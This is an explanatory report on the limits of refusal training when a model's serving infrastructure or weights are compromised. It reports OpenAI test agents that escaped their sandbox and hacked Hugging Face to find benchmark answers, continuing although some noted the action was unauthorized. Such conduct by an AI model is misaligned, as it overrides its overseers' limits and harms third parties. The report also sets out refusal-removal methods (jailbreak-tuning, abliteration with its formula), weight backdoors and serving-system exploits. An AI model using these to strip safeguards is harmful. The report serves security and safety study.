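# Limits of model-level safety training against infrastructure-layer compromise

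## What does safety training change, and which parts of a deployed system does it not reach?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its architecture and its weights, which are billions of learned numbers, determine how it computes an output from an input. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict text of all kinds, some of it harmful. They then change the weights through safety training, which makes the model refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. The part of safety training that teaches the model to refuse is called refusal training.

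Most people use a model through a service that has many other parts. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of software components that includes the model and others such as a user interface, databases, and modules that process inputs and outputs. It notes that such a system faces the same threats as ordinary software, as well as new ones. Safety training acts only on the model. Someone who breaks into the service can reach the other components, and sometimes the model's weights too.

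### One request, from gateway to answer

Suppose a user asks a hosted model for working ransomware. The request first reaches the gateway, which checks the user's key or login, applies rate limits and selects the account's settings. The service then adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. A chat template, a text pattern stored with the model, turns the two into the sequence of tokens (word fragments) that the model reads.

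An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang runs on a compute node, a single server with its processors, GPUs and memory, and has already loaded the weights into GPU memory. It runs the tokens through the model to get a probability for every possible next token. A selection rule picks one, the engine appends it, and this repeats until the answer is complete. A safety classifier, a separate model that inspects requests or answers, may then block the result. If the safety training has worked, the answer is a refusal and the classifier has nothing to block.

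Everything between the request and the answer makes up the serving stack. As a composition of functions, the path looks like this:

y = F(D(f_θ(T(s, x))))

Here x is the user's text, s the system prompt, T the chat template, f_θ the model with weights θ, D the selection of tokens, F the filter, and y the answer. The gateway has no letter because it only admits the request and chooses the settings.

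The formula is a simplification. In practice, D and f_θ alternate, because each token depends on T(s, x) and all the tokens before it. F can also act before the output is complete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, while it is still writing. If the activation pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the stream and a separate check determines whether to block it.

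The formula also leaves out the engine's bookkeeping. To avoid repeating work, the engine caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already read. vLLM keeps this cache in fixed-size blocks, and, as *BlockJack* (2026) points out, a mapping determines which cached state each request reads. If that mapping is corrupted, a request can read the wrong state, so the machine can fail to compute f_θ even when every weight in θ is correct.

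### What training does to the weights

Two methods do most of the work. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects instructions I_i with the responses R_i that the model ought to give, which for a harmful instruction may be a refusal. Training then adjusts θ to make the following loss as small as possible, as Gong, Ran and colleagues, in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, set it out:

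L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(R_i | I_i)

The loss falls as the model gives the desired responses higher probability. Reinforcement learning doesn't require reference answers. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update shifts θ to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods give the model a tendency to respond as trained, which is strongest on inputs that resemble the training examples.

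GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a recent example of how a leading laboratory does safety training. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on synthetic, semi-synthetic and production examples, starting from threat scenarios that cover a broad range of dangerous agents and workflows. For cybersecurity, it added simulated environments in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. It also used adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks against it.

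OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how the company produces such attacks for prompt injection, which means planting malicious instructions in text that a model will read. OpenAI trains an attacking model alongside several defending models. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger attacks. OpenAI used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6 and extended the approach to Astra.

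On a fixed set of hostile prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that contributed nothing to the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the whole improvement.

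According to Gong and colleagues, safety alignment teaches a model to refrain from responding but leaves the harmful knowledge in place. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a software flaw can be exploited) under Daybreak Blue, a setting OpenAI offers to vetted security teams, and 2.4% without it. OpenAI also has a helpful-only version of Astra for measuring abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, and anyone who stole that version would have no refusals to remove.

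Astra also has a stricter refusal mode, which OpenAI trained into the weights and can switch on for accounts it considers risky. The decision about when to use it is made outside the weights.

Some of what users experience as the model's safety comes from the system prompt. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, and that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved matters. With the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic largely dealt with weaknesses around self-harm and child safety by updating the same prompt. This is a reasonable way to fix a problem quickly, but anyone who can delete those instructions can bring back the weaker behaviour without changing the model's weights.

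### The attacker that training assumes

Developers design refusal training against an attacker who sends text. *The Trojan Example* (2025) describes a typical one, a malicious user of a chat page or API who can send and receive strings but knows nothing of the weights and cannot alter token selection beyond the settings on offer. The attacker in OpenAI's self-play has somewhat more access and may control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. In the formula, x should therefore cover any outside text that reaches the model, whoever wrote it, but the attacker still controls nothing other than x.

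Public tests make the same assumption. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful prompts across eleven hazard categories, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around refusals. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The attacker in this benchmark controls the prompt but has no access to the weights, system prompt or internal mechanisms, and modifying the weights is explicitly out of scope. That is fair for a benchmark of prompts, but all eight models have openly available weights that anyone can download and edit, and the 18.65% figure applies only to the unedited versions.

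A safety test of this sort fixes θ, s, T, D and F at the values the developer shipped, varies x over a test set, and counts the harmful answers. An infrastructure attacker, someone who can read, alter or run something inside the serving stack or the weight storage, changes a term that the test held constant. If the attacker changes θ to θ′, the count no longer describes the function that is running.

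A model that withstands every adversarial prompt may still not have suppressed harmful behaviour deeply enough to withstand edits to its weights or activations. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether the two kinds of robustness go together. The study attacked nine variants of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with five methods that work through the input and six that alter the weights or activations. Every safety-tuning method tested was vulnerable to tampering. The study found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between a model's resistance to prompts and its resistance to tampering, though with only nine models it could easily have missed one.

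In their larger experiment, however, versions of a model that were more vulnerable to prompt attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to several kinds of tampering. The experiment covered 65 versions of the same model, from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Prompt tests may therefore help to rank models, but they are a poor guide to how much of the knowledge tampering can recover. The version with the best overall score got 26% on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised that only to 28%, which would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

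An attacker may also want the altered model to get the same test results as before. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who can write to the weights before deployment. The attacker wants the model to comply with a harmful request x when a secret trigger t accompanies it, and to keep refusing x when the trigger is absent. If the attacker achieves both, an operator who reruns the usual refusal benchmark will see nothing wrong.

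Faults in the serving engine can also go unnoticed because few people test for them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reports failures in vLLM and SGLang, including broken isolation between different requests' caches, that the researchers found only by generating many overlapping requests, all of them valid. A refusal benchmark that sends one prompt at a time and grades the reply has no obvious way to find these failures.

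The laboratories' own documents treat safety training and security separately. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) classifies safety fine-tuning as a deployment mitigation and the protection of weights as a security mitigation. It explains that release or unauthorised modification of the weights may allow the removal of any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it. OpenAI likewise describes trained refusals as one layer of defence and lists its security controls separately.

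### Four kinds of access

"Compromise" covers very different situations, and how much of the formula survives depends on what the attacker can do.

| Access | What the attacker controls | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Using stolen credentials | x, and the identity it arrives under | The whole stack, refusals included, at the stolen account's settings |
| Reading weights | A private copy of θ and everything around that copy | The original service; on the copy, only the trained refusals, until the attacker edits them |
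| Writing weights | θ in the running service | The system prompt, template, token selection, filter and account checks |
| Running code on the node | θ, and whichever of s, T, D and F the node holds | Only what runs on other machines |

Stolen credentials are the case in which safety training keeps most of its value, because the thief is still a person sending prompts. The protections that fail are those that depend on knowing who the user is. A thief with a Daybreak Blue account would get the looser setting, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model. Not every stolen credential belongs in this category. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes a March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway software package, in which cloud and code-repository secrets were stolen. A cloud key may give access to the storage that holds the model weights, which would put the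 thief in a different row of the table.

An attacker who only reads and copies the weights does not change the original service, so its users would notice nothing. But the attacker can run the copy with any system prompt, or none, and without a filter, so the only safeguards left are those trained into θ. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes safeguards that survive manipulation of the weights as an unsolved challenge.

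An attacker who can overwrite a deployed model's weights does not need to steal a copy, and the change affects every user of the service. Lee treats the weights of a deployed model as frozen, with nothing a defender can adjust at runtime. This is about right for the defender, but an intruder with write access can change them. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), adversaries with this access can directly enforce behaviour that the developer never intended. A working filter would still stand between the altered model and the user, whereas a stolen copy has no such protection.

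An attacker who can run code on the node may be able to do all of this, depending on the code's privileges. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for protecting models on phones, assumes an attacker who has taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system, and can therefore read or modify any page of memory. An attacker who controls the kernel of an ordinary server can do the same unless the hardware prevents it. That attacker can rewrite s, swap T, force D to choose particular tokens or skip F, without knowing anything about how the model learned to refuse.

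Infrastructure compromise also weakens a precaution that works well against prompts. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two tend not to fail on the same input. Separate training doesn't help if both run on a node that the attacker controls. A classifier on another machine would still help, provided the answer has to pass through it before leaving the system.

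## How do attackers get into model-serving systems, and what have they done there?

Attackers get into model-serving systems much as they get into other servers, through careless code, stolen passwords and machines left open to the internet. These routes differ in how much of the serving stack they let an intruder reach.

### Messages that run as code

A large model often needs several GPUs, so the inference engine runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that send each other messages. Several popular engines send these messages with a library called ZeroMQ. A convenient way to send a Python object is to pack it with pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding the object. The receiving program follows those instructions, which can include any code. Security researchers call this mistake unsafe deserialization. It does little harm as long as only trusted processes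 can send messages.

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks, found in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked any data that arrived at a network socket without checking who had sent it. Meta fixed the flaw that October by switching to JSON, a format that carries data but no instructions. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it is adapted from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

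An attacker who exploits the vulnerability can run code on the compute node, generally with the serving engine's access to the weights and prompts. Oligo adds that one vulnerable node may let the attacker into other internal systems.

Three of the projects fixed the flaw during 2025. vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, Nvidia added a cryptographic check on messages, and Modular stopped using pickle. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete, and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. Other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable engines. Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not describe any real break-in that used it.

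### Model files that run code when loaded

A firewall can keep outsiders from connecting to an engine's sockets, but it doesn't help if the operator downloads a malicious model file. Besides weights, a model file often includes the chat template, T in the formula above. Developers write these templates in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops, so the engine has to execute them. It should do so in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps the template from reaching the rest of the machine.

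SGLang failed to do this in one place, its reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by how well they match a query. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record of the flaw, describes how a malicious template could run an attacker's code on the server. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the victim downloads a model containing the template from a public source such as Hugging Face, and the code runs when a request reaches that endpoint. The attacker gets the same access as with ShadowMQ without having to connect to the server.

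The attack works only if the operator chooses the attacker's model and uses it for reranking. When MITRE published the record on 20 April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of a proof of concept but no real attacks, according to the entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. CISA rated the technical impact as total.

Safety training has no effect on this flaw. The malicious file could contain an exact copy of the weights of a model that refuses every harmful request, and that copy would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

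### Gateways that hold many keys

Companies that use models from several providers often run their own gateway, which forwards each request to the right provider and keeps the API keys for all of them. In the March 2026 compromise that Lee describes, a group called TeamPCP carried out a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. The group published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public index from which Python programmers install packages, so anyone who installed one of those versions also installed the attackers' code.

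In June, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a separate flaw, which LiteLLM had disclosed in April. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that anyone with a valid gateway key, even one with few privileges, could run commands on the machine hosting the gateway. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses, could let attackers do this without a key. CISA's confirmation is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, although no details of the attacks are public.

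On 13 October the security company Check Point described two more flaws. One could let any user of the gateway take full control of it, and the other could expose the provider keys by redirecting the gateway's outgoing requests. LiteLLM has fixed both. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Infosecurity Magazine that these were "familiar application security failures".

An intruder on a gateway gets the keys and can probably read or change the prompts and answers that pass through it. But if the model runs at OpenAI or Anthropic, the intruder is no closer to its weights, and the provider's refusals and filters still apply. The danger is greater where a company hosts its own models behind the gateway. Horizon3.ai says a successful attacker can move into connected AI infrastructure.

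### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. By default its interface requires no password, which is risky on a server that strangers can reach. The Hacker News reports that a flaw disclosed in 2026, CVE-2026-7482, probably affects more than 300,000 servers. An attacker can use a malformed model file to make Ollama copy unrelated parts of its memory into a new model, and then export that model.

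The leaked memory may contain API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. The security company Cyera, which named the flaw Bleeding Llama, points out that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools, whose output then passes through the same memory. The flaw lets the attacker read memory but not alter the model or run code.

Ollama fixed the memory leak in version 0.17.1, but an updated server still has no password unless its operator adds one. Anyone who can reach an open server can still use the commands the attack relies on, which are Ollama's ordinary commands for creating and exporting models. Researchers at another company, Striga, found that Ollama's Windows version doesn't check the signature on its updates. An attacker who controls the reply to an update request could combine this with a related flaw to run code each time the user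 logs in.

### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys, in a limited number of customer accounts. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), Fireworks said at that stage that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed models, training data or queries.

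A second intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders reached those machines through the provider the next day and ran their own workload. Investigators attributed the earlier attack, discovered on 6 October, to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group.

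By 9 November, Fireworks had expanded its list of what the intruders had reached. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's notice, which lists billing records and descriptions of customers' resources and, for a few customers, secrets, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports, citing Bloomberg, that the files numbered in the tens of thousands.

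The unfinished weights are the closest thing to stolen model weights in any of these breaches. Fireworks specialises in openly available models, so the weights were probably customers' own adaptations of them. Losing them could hurt the customers, but it is far less serious than the theft of a leading laboratory's model.

Fireworks says it has no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service, which does not keep them by default. But UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion, a customer that makes workplace software, found that the intruders had obtained transcripts of its users' conversations with Notion's AI. Both statements may be true, because Notion had been using Fireworks to classify conversations for an analytics feature, and the transcripts may have come from files stored for that purpose.

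The most elaborate consequences were at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how the attacker used an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks to get into a storage area containing records of coding sessions. Some of those records contained credentials for other Cursor systems. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to plant a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received the extension, which tried to install a back door on their machines. The attacker therefore altered ordinary software that Cursor was serving to its users, but did not change the model behind it.

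### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for people to download. An intruder who could change its model files could change θ for everyone who later downloaded them, without breaking into those users' servers.

The intruders in July 2026 were AI agents running on OpenAI models. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their refusals of cyber requests for the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. The agents escaped from their test environment to the internet and searched for the benchmark's solutions. They operated from an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. *The runaway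 OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not breached.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. A malicious dataset caused the company's data-processing machines to run code, the same kind of failure as ShadowMQ and the SGLang flaw. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters and collected credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services.

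On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and that it had checked its published software packages and found them clean. In a later, fuller account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company added that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

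Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from the agents' logs and compared them with its own logs, which makes this better evidence than most companies can offer after a breach. It is weaker evidence about whether the agents could have altered a model, because they were looking for test answers and had no reason to alter one. OpenAI reports that an agent had found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, all with write access. Such a credential normally lets its holder change files in the account it belongs to, which may include model weights.

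The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July. Two days later, OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models had driven the intrusion.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It recommends that other defenders have such a model ready in advance, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures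 on hosted models.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily stop it from choosing a harmful way to carry out a permitted task. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the action was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued anyway. Full refusals might still have prevented it.

### Stolen keys

Many criminals who attack AI platforms want keys that let them use models at someone else's expense. They run the models themselves or resell the access, a practice that security companies call LLMJacking. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications, including Fireworks, that reported incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group.

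Wiz tracked keys stolen from two companies, Infobae reports. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes with a single request. One key then received a few calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived in 30 hours and roughly 90% of them succeeded. The other surfaced after a week in what looked like a resale pool and received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Together, the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Google's incident responders at Mandiant have seen losses reach $1 million at some organisations, according to Greig.

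These figures measure how much the thieves used the models but don't show how often the models refused. Someone using a stolen key still faces the model's refusals and the provider's filters, and the provider can cancel the key.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members had tried to get past those protections. The network used keys stolen from customers to reach Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models and resold the access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft alleged that the network's software included ways of getting around Microsoft's content filters. The defendants had to jailbreak the model because they were using customers' accounts, where the filters were still running. An intruder on the compute node might not have needed to do so.

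### Has anyone stolen or altered the weights of a major model?

There appears to be no public case of intruders stealing a frontier model's weights. The victims of the breaches above also have not reported that intruders changed a served model's weights to remove its refusals.

One likely reason is that altering a model's weights takes more work than stealing a key and earns a reseller nothing extra from customers who only want cheap access. A stolen key can be on sale within days. Someone who wants a model without refusals can download an open one and edit it instead of breaking into a system. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that tampering with served weights is not yet a common criminal business.

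It is much weaker evidence that nobody has done it. Both theft and careful alteration can go unnoticed, and even noisy intrusions can take a long time to understand. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know its significance. In October, Fireworks had no evidence that models had been accessed, but in November it reported exposed weights. A company that discovers a theft of weights may also keep it quiet.

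The absence of a case is no evidence that existing defences would stop an attacker who tried. An attacker who exploited ShadowMQ or the SGLang flaw would be running code on the server that holds the weights in memory.

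## What is left of safety training once an attacker has a copy of the weights?

When an attacker copies the weights from such a server, the only safeguards that still apply are the refusals trained into the weights. The attacker can then edit and test the copy as often as they like, and the provider cannot see or stop this.

Researchers can study attacks on stolen weights using openly available models, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as a thief. They have used such models to develop two main ways of removing refusals. In one, the attacker trains the model a little further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In the other, the attacker deletes a single direction from the model's internal activations, without any further training.

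### Training the refusals away

An attacker can use the same supervised fine-tuning as the developer, with a helpful answer in place of each refusal. Safety training leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, so the attacker mostly needs to get it to answer rather than teach it anything new.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues were among the first to show that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples can badly damage its refusals. They also warned, according to Gong and colleagues, that legitimate users might accidentally do the same damage by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

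Gong and colleagues compared several ways of undoing safety training on three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They changed the system prompt, fine-tuned the models, and edited the parts of the network that store particular facts. Fine-tuning on harmful answers worked best. Training on examples from a single topic also made the models more willing to help with others, which suggests that the attack weakens a general tendency to refuse. The researchers also undid the safety training without using harmful answers, by training the models to represent harmful requests internally the way they represent harmless ones.

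Removing safety training also takes little computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) used LoRA with 64 harmful examples on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B. It then tested the models with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86. The 8-billion-parameter models from the same families reached 0.83 and 0.81 under the same kind of attack, so the larger models were no harder to tamper with.

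Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, used a stronger variant called jailbreak-tuning. They added a jailbreak phrase to the prompts in both training and testing, so that the model learned to comply when the phrase was present. They suspect this works well because it focuses all of the training on one weak point. They attacked a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and three closed models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before the attack, the models refused almost every request on StrongREJECT, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

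The researchers never had the closed models' weights. They used the companies' fine-tuning services, where the company controls the training method and may screen the data. A thief would face neither restriction. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple filter on the answers would have protected the closed models against their attack, but stolen weights don't include that filter.

High scores of this kind can overstate the danger. One version of the R1 model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the attack had wiped out its reasoning and made its answers much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore reported a milder version, whose answers they read and found typically detailed.

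### Deleting the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the chat models they studied depends on a single direction in the models' activations. For each token, a model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. When a request looks harmful, the vector shifts in that direction, and the model refuses.

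To find that direction, the attacker runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averages the vectors h for each set, and subtracts:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests), scaled to length 1

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. The attacker keeps the candidate whose removal does most to stop the model refusing.

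Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, sets out the edit that makes the removal permanent, which researchers call weight orthogonalization or abliteration. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that an input x makes it add Wx. The attacker replaces W with

W' = W − r rᵀW

The product rᵀW gives the amount that each input to the matrix contributes along r. Multiplying by r turns those amounts back into vectors pointing along r, and the subtraction removes them from the output. To check that nothing is left along r, multiply the new matrix by rᵀ:

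rᵀW' = rᵀW − (rᵀr)(rᵀW) = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0

The middle step works because r has length 1, so rᵀr = 1. Therefore rᵀ(W'x) = 0 for every x, and no prompt, however harmful, can make this matrix write along r. Once the attacker has edited every matrix that writes to the stream, the model can no longer add anything in the refusal direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then:

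- rᵀW = (0.6·2 + 0.8·1, 0.6·1 + 0.8·3) = (2, 3)
- r rᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4)
- W' has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6)
- rᵀW' = (0.48 − 0.48, −0.48 + 0.48) = (0, 0)

For the input x = (1, 0), the original matrix writes (2, 1). That vector is 2r + (0.8, −0.6), or two units along r and one unit at right angles to it. The edited matrix writes only the second part, (0.8, −0.6). Here the edit removes one of the two dimensions that the matrix can write to. The residual stream of a real model has thousands of dimensions and loses only one, which helps explain why the model usually keeps most of its abilities.

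The attacker needs only two lists of requests and enough computing power to run the model, with no harmful answers required. The edit changes matrices in every layer, so it suits someone who has the whole weights file. An intruder who can flip only a few bits in a running model needs a different method.

### How much ability does the model lose?

Halloran applied both methods to six open models, three of them ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from StrongREJECT and the average relative loss on seven tests of ordinary ability.

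| Model | Refusals before | After jailbreak-tuning | After deleting the direction | Ability lost (tuning / deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% / 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% / 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% / 5.4% |
| Llama-8B trained on R1's output | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% / 1.1% |
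| Qwen-14B trained on R1's output | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% / 5.5% |

Deletion removed more refusals on three of the six models, and jailbreak-tuning removed more on the other three. Deletion did far less harm to the models' abilities. Jailbreak-tuning raised the share of the models' summaries that contained factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points, while deletion left it about the same. Three of the jailbreak-tuned models gave less help with cyberattacks than they had before the tuning.

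Halloran concludes that deletion is more dangerous than fine-tuning, but the experiment put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because only 2% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. An attacker would choose that mixture to get past a provider's checks on training data, which someone with stolen weights doesn't face.

Hossain and colleagues tested fine-tuning more fairly. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their versions of jailbreak-tuning used only harmful examples. For each attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least nine-tenths of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Within that limit, the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 on StrongREJECT. Careless fine-tuning can still badly damage a model. When the researchers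 selected only for harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. An attacker can avoid this damage by testing several versions.

Deleting the refusal direction was less reliable on the reasoning models, where it cut refusals by an average of 29%, compared with 74% on the chat models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still refused seven requests in ten. Two of the reasoning models had refused fewer than half of the requests before deletion, so there were fewer refusals to remove. Still, the leading models today are reasoning models, and the evidence for a single refusal direction is weaker for them than for chat models.

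### Training against a simulated attacker

If a few training steps can remove refusals, perhaps a developer can find weights on which those steps don't work. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known attempt, TAR (tampering attack resistance).

TAR trains the model in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker, taking the current weights and fine-tuning them for several steps on harmful answers. The outer loop measures how harmful the attacked model has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Simplified from the account by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

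E_a[H(a(θ))] + λR(θ)

Here a is a simulated attack and a(θ) is the weights it produces. H increases with the attacked model's preference for harmful answers over refusals, and E_a averages H over the attacks in the developer's collection. R increases as the model's behaviour on ordinary text gets worse, and λ sets how much R counts.

TAR's developers described it as the first method to withstand the attacks they considered, but Kuo and colleagues note that other researchers had already defeated it with simple variations of the fine-tuning attack. A fine-tuning attack has many settings, including the data, the number of steps, the size of each step and which weights are trained. The developer can simulate only a sample of the combinations and has to do so before releasing the model, while the attacker can search afterwards for one that works.

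The searches by Hossain and colleagues show how much the settings matter. Their 21 models included five that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. For each of the 21, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, from 0.88, but the hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the unhardened version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

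Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. In the most telling experiment, they tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster cut the harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would have looked excellent if they had tested nothing else. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82.

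An attacker can also skip fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tried deleting the refusal direction from models protected by TAR and by SEAM. SEAM arranges the weights so that training the model to give harmful answers also damages its ordinary competence, leaving the attacker with a broken model. Deletion involves no training steps, so it doesn't trigger this damage.

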